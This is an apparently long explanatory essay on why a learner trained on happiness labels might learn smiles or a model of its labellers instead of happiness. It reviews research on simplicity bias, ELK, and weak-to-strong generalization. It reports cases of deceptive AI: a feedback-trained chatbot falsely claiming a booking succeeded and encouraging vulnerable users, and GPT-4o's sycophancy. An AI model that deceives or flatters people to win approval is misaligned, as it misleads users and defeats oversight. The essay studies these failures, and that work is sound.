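Even the expression label depends somewhat on who supplies it, and a machine that copies its labellers would copy their differences too. *Familiar Faces Look Happier Than Unfamiliar Ones*, from UC San Diego, describes experiments in which students judged faces they had unknowingly seen before to be happier than new faces with the same degree of smile. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), people in six countries matched 12 kinds of expression, including joy, to equivalent emotion words. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *Data-driven psychophysical methods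 to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), an article on designing virtual characters, notes that a broad smile can suggest competence in Western societies and naivety in Eastern ones.

Machines have become good at labelling expressions. In 2017, 38 programs trained on a million images competed at detecting individual facial movements in everyday pictures, and Barrett and colleagues report that their accuracy fell below 83%. *Identification of smile events using automated facial expression recognition* (2025) tested a smile detector on 79 clips selected from videos of autism assessments. The detector found 27 of the 28 smiles that human raters had marked and raised a false alarm in 2 of the other 51 clips. This task was easier because the program only had to detect smiles, but for smiles the result is close to the human-level recognition Hibbard expected. The study measured accuracy against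 the raters' judgement that a child was smiling, so the result does not show whether the child was happy.

### What a perfect smile detector would get right

Suppose a machine never makes a mistake about whether someone is smiling. How often could it tell whether the person is happy? The answer depends on rates that nobody has measured well, so the numbers here are invented. People are happy 60% of the time, and they smile in 50% of their happy moments and 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, that gives:

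| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not happy | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

A smile is quite informative here, since 300 of the 360 smiling moments (83%) are happy. But most moments have no smile, and people are happy in 47% of those. The best available rule, answering "happy" for a smile and "not happy" otherwise, is right in 300 + 340 = 640 cases, or 64%. A machine that ignored the face and always answered "happy" would be right 60% of the time.

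More photographs or a better network would not raise the 64% if the network learns only whether a person is smiling, because a contented person and a miserable one with the same straight face give it identical inputs. Real faces carry more information than that, so a real system could do better, but it would still have a similar limit.

The 83% also depends on how often people are happy. If the two smiling rates stayed the same but people were happy only 20% of the time, as they might be at a funeral, 1,000 moments would contain 100 happy smiles and 120 unhappy ones. A smile would then mean happiness only 45% of the time. A classifier trained on wedding photographs would overestimate the chance that a smile at the funeral meant happiness, because its training data contained more happy people.

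### What other evidence would add

Hibbard's 2001 column listed voices and body language as well as smiles. Keltner and Cordaro, who defend the view that basic emotions have distinctive signals, make a similar point in Emotion Researcher's *Debate*. They accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and argue that researchers should also look at gaze, voice, head and body movements, touch, and how an expression unfolds over time.

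In the invented example, suppose that a cheerful voice is as common as a smile in each mood, and that the two occur independently within a given mood. A machine that answers "happy" when it detects either one is right 74% of the time, up from 64% with smiles alone. Repeated observation helps more. If a mood lasts through ten separate glimpses of a face, a machine that answers "happy" after seeing at least three smiles is right about 90% of the time.

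Both calculations assume that the errors are independent, but often they won't be. A shop assistant who is paid to be cheerful fakes a cheerful voice along with the smile, and does it all day. Extra recordings of the same performance raise the machine's confidence without improving its accuracy.

Knowing the situation would help identify some of these cases. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* opens with a close-up of a woman's face that is easy to misread until the full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating her win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A machine given the information that the shop assistant was at work could likewise discount the smile. But a labeller who relies on the situation can also be wrong, for example by assuming that everybody at a party is enjoying it. Dawel and colleagues make this objection to experiments that assume viewers feel the mood of the film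 clip they are shown.

Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity that consistently identifies one emotion, which is why most studies compare faces with what people report feeling. These reports are the closest thing to a label for the feeling itself, though people can misjudge their feelings or lack words for them. Errors in the reports probably weaken the measured correlations, so the true correlation between face and feeling may be somewhat higher than .3.

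Reports are even more important for life satisfaction, which has no distinctive facial expression, but they have weaknesses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in which such reports shifted with the weather or with finding a dime, though the significance of those results is disputed. It also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before his diagnosis because he now sees it differently, but who still thinks he is worse off. A machine that recorded only his satisfaction would classify the illness as an improvement.

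Later regret could help a machine judge drugged pleasure, the hardest of the cases set out at the start. Someone on a euphoria drug may smile, sound cheerful and sincerely report feeling wonderful, so every signal taken at the time supports the label "happy". After the drug wears off, the person might judge the experience differently. Hibbard's 2004 design gave long-term happiness a heavy weight largely for this reason. But regret comes late, sometimes years after the machine has acted, and it never comes if the drug's effect is permanent.

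## Why learners often take the simpler feature first

One reader of *Magical Categories* asked whether "tank" or "cloudy" is the simpler concept. The answer matters because neural networks tend to learn the simpler rules among those that fit their labels, a tendency called simplicity bias. Predicting whether a network trained on smiling faces will learn only the smile requires a measure of how simple a rule is and an account of how much accuracy the network gives up for simplicity.

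### The cheapest description of the labels

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures simplicity in bits. It builds on the older principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Suppose two people have the same photographs, but only the first has the labels and wants to send them to the second. Sending "happy" or "not happy" takes one bit per photograph. If the labels follow a pattern, sending a rule and then corrections for its mistakes takes fewer bits. The description length is the bits for the rule plus the bits for the corrections.

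A rule here gives each label a probability. If it gives probability q to the label that turns out to be correct, that label costs −log2(q) bits. A label rated 99% likely costs about 0.014 bits, one rated 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one rated 1% likely costs 6.6 bits. Confident mistakes are expensive. For N examples, the expected total for a rule p is:

total = L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule. H is the number of bits per label needed to encode the randomness that no rule could predict. D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that p needs because its probabilities are off. Since H is the same for every rule, the choice between rules depends only on L(p) + N × D(p).

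The first term is a fixed cost, while the second grows with every example. A crude rule that is cheap to state therefore has the lowest total when examples are few, and an accurate but expensive one can overtake it later. The switch comes where the two totals are equal:

L(shortcut) + N × D(shortcut) = L(concept) + N × D(concept)

N = (L(concept) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(concept))

To apply the formula to faciness with invented numbers, suppose that stating the shortcut "has a smile shape" takes 100 bits and stating the concept of happiness takes 2,100. The concept fits the labels as well as any rule can, and the shortcut is worse by 0.05 bits per example. The learner then switches to the concept at 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 examples. Now suppose that pretraining, an earlier and broader stage of learning, has given the machine most of what it needs to express the concept, so that stating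 it takes only another 300 bits. If the shortcut still takes 100, the switch comes at 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 examples.

| Training examples | Shortcut (bits) | Concept from scratch (bits) | Concept after pretraining (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 2,100 | 300 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 2,100 | 300 |
| 40,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | 300 |

A shortcut produces a gap of 0.05 bits if it is wrong about once in 180 examples and the concept is always right. The 40,000 examples would then include about 220 counterexamples, such as forced smiles labelled "not happy". After pretraining, about 22 would be enough. The number of counterexamples is more useful than the total because most examples don't help distinguish the two rules.

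If the shortcut and the concept always agree in training, they fit the data equally well, so the learner never switches from the shortcut to the concept, however many examples it sees. Yudkowsky's smiley example is such a case, so the learner keeps favoring whichever of "smile shape" and "smile on a living person" is simpler.

### Coloured digits

The hypothesis is that ordinary training ends up with roughly the rule that this sum would select, even though the network does not calculate the sum as it trains. To test this, Marty and colleagues needed a value for L(p), which nobody can read off a network's weights.

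They estimated L(p) from how quickly a network learns the rule, so a rule counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. They trained networks on more and more examples in which only one feature was informative, and at each stage measured how many bits it took to encode the next labels. Labels take more bits before the network has learned the feature than after, and the sum of those extra bits is the estimate. For example, if the first 500 labels each take 0.6 bits more than they eventually would, and the next 1,000 each take 0.1 bits more, the estimate is 300 + 100 = 400 bits.

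The test images were handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether each digit was 5 or more. The researchers coloured every digit red or green. In one group of images, red went with the high digits and green with the low ones, and in another group the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, 75% of the images came from one group, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time. The shape of the digit always gave the right label but took longer to learn. The formula predicted that networks trained on few images would use colour and those trained on more would use shape. To see which feature a network was using, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The networks changed from colour to shape at about the predicted training set size, but the change was gradual, whereas the formula describes a sudden switch.

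In the second experiment, more data hurt instead of helping. The two groups were the same size, which made colour useless on its own, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. They also added a watermark to the edge of each image, using 50 patterns for one group and 50 different patterns for the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's group and then use the colour to predict its label, even if the label had been flipped.

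Shape was the robust feature here, because it would still work on a new group with new watermarks. Networks relied on shape most when they had a medium amount of data. With more data they moved to the watermarks, which were more complicated but predicted the training labels better. So more data of the same kind can make a learner worse at the intended task if some intricate feature predicts the labels better than the intended concept does. Labellers' consistent errors could be such a feature.

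The researchers then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Networks abandoned colour earlier when it was less reliable, and moved to watermarks later when there were more of them. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, at least in small networks. But the theory uses the speed at which a network learns each feature separately, not just the images, to predict which feature will dominate when they compete. That is still informative, since the competition could have turned out differently. To predict when a network would switch from smiles to happiness, though, researchers would first have to train networks on happiness with the smiles made uninformative, which would require accurate labels.

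Marty and colleagues point out further limits. They used simple networks and toy images because estimating L(p) requires training many networks from scratch. Their candidate rules each use a separate set of features, whereas in most real tasks several features each help a little and a network can combine them. Recognizing happiness is clearly one of those tasks, since it draws on faces, voices and circumstances. They infer the benefit of pretraining from their theory but did not test it.

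### Earlier experiments

The clearest demonstration of simplicity bias comes from an older paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The researchers made each image by joining a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or truck, one above the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could get the label from either half.

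Four standard image networks each learned the task perfectly using only the digit. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to chance. When they replaced the vehicles at random, the networks' accuracy and confidence stayed the same. One of the same networks could learn the vehicles, reaching 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicle half alone. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the test and reports similar results, with accuracy of about 48% for random digits and 99.9% for random vehicles. A training penalty meant to favour simpler functions made no difference, as one might expect when the simple feature is the unwanted one.

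The formula predicts this outcome. The digit is cheaper and at least as accurate, so nothing in the training data ever favours the vehicle.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues looks harder to explain. They built artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the class correctly 95% of the time and many complex features that always did. Separating the two classes took one cut-off on the simple feature but six on each complex one, where the classes alternated in seven bands. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new cases right. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and got 100%.

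The networks had enough data to learn the better rule, but under the formula they should switch only if that rule saves more bits than it takes to learn. The simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, where guessing takes one bit each, so switching could save only about 0.1 bits per example. A complex rule that a network can learn only after seeing much of the training set might take 0.3 or 0.5 bits per example to learn, averaged over the whole set, which is more than it would save. A learner may therefore have enough data to learn the intended concept when nothing else is available, but too little when an easy substitute is present.

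These experiments use artificial images because features are easier to define when researchers put them there. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noting that there is no general and rigorous definition of a "feature". In a photograph of a person laughing, it is much harder to separate the smile from the evidence of happiness.

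In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. The researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable and never more so. They then made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal.

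When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied mainly on it even when it was less predictive. A statistically optimal classifier also makes some use of a less reliable feature, so the researchers counted only the reliance beyond that. This excess reliance grew as they added layers. In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square each carried information about the label, and enlarging the circle was enough to make a network rely too much on its colour.

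They also analysed simplified two-layer networks mathematically. In a linear network, amplification creates no bias. In one that uses ReLU, a common function that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is how strongly the feature is amplified and μ is how far apart the two classes lie on it. If one feature has half the separation of another but three times the amplification, the output is more sensitive to it, because 3 × 0.5 is more than 1 × 1.

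In one test, Hermann and colleagues trained networks to predict which faces in a large collection of photographs were labeled "attractive", and varied how closely that label went with smiling. As the link became stronger, accuracy rose for faces where the smile predicted the right label and fell for faces where it predicted the wrong one. Both effects were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. So a smile is a highly available feature, at least compared with whatever made people call a face attractive. That supports the idea that a network trained on happiness labels would learn the smile first. It doesn't show that the network would learn only the smile, since happiness and attractiveness may not be equally hard to learn.

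Amplifying a signal changes how quickly a network learns the feature, even though it adds no information and leaves the concept unchanged. On the compression account, this changes L(p).

### When the harder feature survives

A network may contain information that doesn't affect its answers. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) looked for information about the vehicle in five networks that were trained on the paired images and depended on the digit. Yunis trained a linear classifier, about the simplest kind, to tell cars from trucks using only the activity in the networks' middle layers. It was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

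The middle layers had therefore kept some information about the harder half of the image, the vehicle. But this is weak evidence that the networks had learned anything about vehicles. A linear classifier that works directly on the pixels of that half gets 68.9%, so the middle layers may simply have passed along some of the pixel information.

Yunis also found a way to make networks use the vehicle. After training one network, Yunis identified the three input patterns that each layer's weights responded to most strongly. In the first layer, the top two were digit detectors. The next network had to learn the same task without those patterns, and each later network lost three more per layer. At first, swapping the digits made almost every answer wrong and swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors in more than 60% of cases. Blocking the digit patterns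 had made the digit rule increasingly hard to learn, until the vehicle rule was easier.

The later networks made more mistakes on new images, because the vehicles are harder to recognise. The method also did not carry over to larger image networks, where a set trained with it scored 30.4% on unfamiliar data, compared with 29.8% for a set trained independently from different starting points.

Other experiments suggest that a shortcut can cause a network to lose part of the intended feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers of a network on ordinary images and others on images with a shortcut, such as a digit blended into the corner of a photograph, to measure how much each group of layers contributed to the drop in accuracy on ordinary images. Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the shortcut, and deeper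 layers mostly by discarding features that would have been useful without it. No single group of layers accounted for the whole drop, and the pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network. Retraining only the last layer may therefore not fully repair a network, because that layer can use only what the layers before it have kept.

Even if the information survives, training may not be able to get a network to use it. The usual advice is to balance the data so that the shortcut is right no more often than chance. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where balancing made things worse. They gave small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. The test used 2,048 lists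 for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and a network passed if it got all of them right at some point in training.

| Share of training lists where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head: networks that passed | Two layers, two attention heads: networks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

A shortcut that was usually right made the larger networks more likely to learn the true rule. The proposed explanation is shortcut saturation. Training changes a network in proportion to its errors, so once the network has learned a shortcut that works for 90% of the lists, those lists cause almost no further change. The remaining 10% keep producing large errors and come to dominate training. In the larger networks, their influence ended up about 17 times as strong as that of the other 90%. A network with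 two layers apparently has room to build the true rule while keeping the shortcut for a time, but most of the smaller networks stayed stuck on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang say that they observed these changes together and did not establish what caused what.

The result does not fit the compression account well. At 50% the shortcut is worthless and leaves a full bit per list to encode, while at 90% it leaves about 0.47 bits. By the formula, the true rule should therefore win with roughly half as many examples when the data are balanced. The smallest networks moved in that direction, but the larger ones moved the opposite way. A likely reason is that the formula compares finished rules without accounting for whether training can find them. The parity of a sum is unusually hard to find by small steps, because knowing four of the five numbers is no help. The larger networks made no progress on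 the balanced data because there was nothing easier to learn first.

It is too early to draw practical advice from these results. Imbalance had an effect in all four tasks that Chou and Hoang tried, but larger networks did not have an advantage in all of them, and on one task a single-layer network did best. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 networks passed at some point, but 15 of those later fell back on the shortcut. Odd-or-even sums are also not much like happiness, where partial evidence does help, so someone who can tell a forced smile from a real one only some of the time has still learned something.

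Simplicity bias also varies in strength and can sometimes help. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions research on transformers whose bias is so extreme that they fail on some noisy datasets, and on networks with specially designed components that favour complex functions instead. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the strength of the bias in CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and text. Models with a stronger bias were more accurate on images from unfamiliar sources, while those with a weaker bias were better at resisting adversarial attacks, which resemble the smiley scenario more closely. In these attacks, someone makes the slight change to an image that is most likely to fool that particular model.

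### What makes happiness harder than a smile

In all these experiments, the "harder" feature is the one that a particular learner takes longer to learn from particular data. Researchers made features easier by amplifying or enlarging them, and harder by blocking the parts of the network that detected them, without changing what the features meant. The answer to the reader's question about tanks and clouds therefore depends on the learner. For a network starting from raw pixels, overall brightness is very easy to learn and a tank is hard. A network that already recognises vehicles can learn "tank" much more easily.

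Hibbard's "relatively simple machines" would have started with little more than the recordings and their labels. They could easily have learned to detect an upturned mouth, but to learn what happiness is, they would also have had to learn about people, pretence and circumstances from the same examples. If evolution has equipped Hibbard's babies to treat a smiling face as part of a person with feelings, they have less to learn to acquire the concept of happiness.

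Builders can also change the data. A few hundred forced smiles with accurate labels might be enough to make the learner abandon the smile rule. But for the learner to choose the concept of happiness, the concept must also be shorter than every other rule that fits, including a patched smile rule. Suppose the builders add dolls and statues labelled "not happy", and the rule "smile shape, except on dolls and statues" takes 250 bits to state, while the concept takes 2,100. The patched rule corrects all the new mistakes and is much shorter, so the learner would adopt it. It would still count a molecular smiley as happy, because a molecular smiley is neither a doll nor a statue. Counterexamples favour the concept only when they are so varied that listing the exceptions takes more bits than stating what they have in common.

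When two rules agree on every training example, the learner picks the one with the shorter description, which need not be the cruder one. Shortening the description of happiness would therefore help even where counterexamples can't. A person who sees ten photographs labelled "happy" and ten labelled "not happy" will probably guess that the labels are about happiness, because that concept is already familiar and describing mouth shapes would take more effort. If pretraining cut the description of happiness to 80 bits while the smile shape still took 100, a learner would start with happiness and, provided the labels were accurate, have no reason to leave it. Pretraining presumably shortens the description of smiles too, so experiments are needed to find out which is shorter.

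## When the learner predicts the labeller instead of the feeling

People who label faces make mistakes, many of them systematic, such as taking posed smiles for real ones. A learner that learns to reproduce these mistakes is a labeller model, because it predicts what the labeller will say. It can match the labels better than a learner that correctly identifies who is happy.

The second commenter in the 2022 LessWrong discussion argued against Hibbard that a capable classifier would learn what looks happy to humans, because it can lower its prediction error by modelling the labellers and their errors. A machine rewarded by that classifier would become good at deceiving people about who is happy. In the extreme, the commenter thought, the result might be surprisingly close to a universe of smiley faces after all, except that each scene would convince a rater who watched it on video for 15 seconds.

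The labeller model fails in almost the opposite way to faciness. Faciness is cruder than the labeller's judgement, so it accepts a drawing that no labeller would call happy. A labeller model matches the labeller's judgement, so it rejects the drawing but accepts a forced smile that looks sincere or a well-faked recording. More data and a more capable learner can fix a crude rule, but they make this failure more likely.

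### How many mistakes it takes

In the earlier example, the concept of happiness took 2,100 bits to state. Suppose a labeller model takes 10,100, because it also has to describe what the labeller notices, assumes and overlooks, and suppose it saves 0.01 bits per example by predicting the labeller's mistakes. By the same switching formula as before, it overtakes happiness at

N = (10,100 − 2,100) / 0.01 = 800,000 examples.

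A saving of 0.01 bits corresponds to one patterned mistake in about 1,160 labels, so the 800,000 examples would contain roughly 690 mistakes.

Now suppose pretraining has taught the learner a lot about people. That cuts the cost of happiness to 300 bits, as before, but it also makes it easier to describe how people judge one another. If the labeller model now costs 1,300 bits, it overtakes happiness at 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 examples, or about 86 mistakes. With the smile shape still at 100 bits, the cheapest rule at each stage is:

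| Learner | Smile shape | Happiness | Labeller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | up to 40,000 examples | 40,000 to 800,000 | beyond 800,000 |
| After pretraining | up to 4,000 examples | 4,000 to 100,000 | beyond 100,000 |

Pretraining helps both rivals. Happiness becomes the cheapest rule ten times sooner, but the labeller model replaces it eight times sooner.

One mistake in 1,160 is also far better than anyone could expect from labels based on faces. If the labeller makes a patterned mistake in one label out of 20, the labeller model saves about 0.29 bits per example. With the other numbers unchanged, the smile rule then needs the fewest total bits up to about 30,000 examples from scratch, or 3,600 after pretraining, and the labeller model needs the fewest after that, so happiness is never the rule that needs the fewest.

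Only patterned mistakes have this effect. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, cost every rule the same.

### Reporting the truth or simulating the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the fuller form of the argument. It describes an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a security camera would show after each possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best to them. A plan that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond would then score as well as one that stops a thief.

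The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, or it could not forecast the video. So the researchers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple scenes in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms.
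- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

They disagree only when the video would fool the person. A happiness classifier faces the same choice whenever someone smiles convincingly without being happy.

If the labels contain any systematic mistake, the human simulator fits them better, because it copies the mistake. If the labels are perfect, the two reporters fit equally well, and the result depends on which one the learning method favours. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, builders can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They mention that Yudkowsky had raised the same worry about labels, and that he seemed tentatively optimistic about handling it in contemporary systems but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful ones.

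For most of their report, they assume perfect labels and look for a way to make training produce the translator instead of the simulator. One candidate is a penalty on complexity, which would favour the translator only if it is the simpler of the two. It may well be, since it needs only the entries for the concepts in question, while the simulator needs a person's whole picture of the world and way of reasoning. The invented figures above, 300 bits against 1,300, reflect the same intuition. But the simulator's complexity depends only on how complicated the human is, whereas the translator's grows as the predictor's way of representing the world gets further from ours. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, the translator would need a very long definition of "a person is in the room". If the gap is large enough, the simulator becomes simpler, and the penalty would then favour it even with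 flawless labels.

Penalising computation time has a similar counterexample, though the researchers were more hopeful about this approach. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the predictor's internal state changes. A simulator could do this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers consistent with the video.

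Christiano and colleagues also expected prior knowledge of people to help the simulator. The predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and if it trains together with the reporter, they thought the reporter would almost inevitably reuse that model. They doubted that having humans in the predictor's world would make the translator any easier to get.

These are worst-case arguments. The researchers reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, even if that situation is unlikely. They still found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. Experiments are needed to find out how often learners copy their labellers in practice.

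### Whether strong models copy weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran such experiments at OpenAI with a small language model in the role of the human labeller. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

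gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that perfectly predicted the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor, and typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where the labels disagreed, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. Students also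 outperformed their supervisors on photographs. A classifier built on a stronger network was right 64.2% of the time when it learned from an old image network that was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct labels.

The students did worst on the task most like Hibbard's, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

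The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they agreed on some wrong answers. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. This matches the order in the table above, with the intended concept first and the labeller model later. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but nobody can find that moment without correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that the strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

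Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. That is the most encouraging result for anyone worried about labeller models. But it may depend on what kind of mistakes they were, which Burns and colleagues tested separately. They made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors:

- When they flipped labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
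- When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student hardly improved on it.
- When they added random flips to a supervisor of that second kind, the student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the noise and kept the pattern.

A large language model probably has little reason to learn how GPT-2 goes wrong, but it was trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people, so human errors may be much easier for it to reproduce. Burns and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their set-up, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make imitation a more serious danger than in these experiments.

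Later work has mostly tried to explain why students improve on their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student can represent more than its teacher, it trains under stronger or different constraints, or it stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out the mathematics for simple linear students, which inherit whatever part of the supervisor's error they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will learn from it. If the same holds for large networks, a model that can represent exactly how people misread faces would filter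 out very little of their error.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident wrong labels can make a student fail completely when the test cases differ from the training cases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses when misleading correlations in the data cause the method to fail and proposes a remedy.

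### Training on approval

Chatbot users also supply labels when they press thumbs up or thumbs down. Their ratings record whether a reply pleased them, which is roughly the signal Hibbard wanted, and companies have a commercial reason to train on it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training does in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and repeatedly adjusted it towards replies that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down. Other language models played the users.

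One of their four settings closely resembles the diamond and the camera. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem. After training, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They rated it highly if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

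Most real users would not reward inappropriate encouragement, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to identify these vulnerable users from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions included hints that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held without those hints.

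This experiment is better evidence that a chatbot models its labellers than general flattery would be. A chatbot that agrees with everybody may have learned only the crude shortcut that agreement gets good ratings. In this experiment, that shortcut would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%. To get high ratings from both groups, the chatbot had to predict which kind of rater it was talking to.

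Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another language model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about the flight but more often talked the user out of booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't change after the training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

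The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, and they chose situations where they expected trouble. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite a concurrent user study in which training on human judgements made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

### The GPT-4o episode

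A milder form of the problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had an enormous number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

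The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

The tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The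 restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change on its own, so its account does not show how much of the shift came from the ratings. The account also does not establish that GPT-4o had learned to predict individual users, since a general tendency to agree would explain most of what the company described. But OpenAI used approval as a proxy for benefit to users both in training and in the decision to release, and missed the same fault each time.

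### Leaving the labeller out

If labellers introduce errors, a builder might try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label the examples itself. Their method searches for a set of labels where the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The idea is that such a set probably follows one concept the model already has.

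The researchers tried the method on a task people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time with its own labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse when its prompt contained the human labels. So a model can have a better grasp of a concept than the people who label it, and their labels can make it perform worse. The method did no better than chance when the researchers secretly counted poems that mention the sun as better, because the model had no way to infer this preference.

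A pretrained model surely represents happiness better than it represents one person's private taste in poems. But "looks happy to people" is also a coherent concept, and one labeller's verdicts are easy to predict from one another. A search for coherent labels could find labels for being happy or for looking happy.

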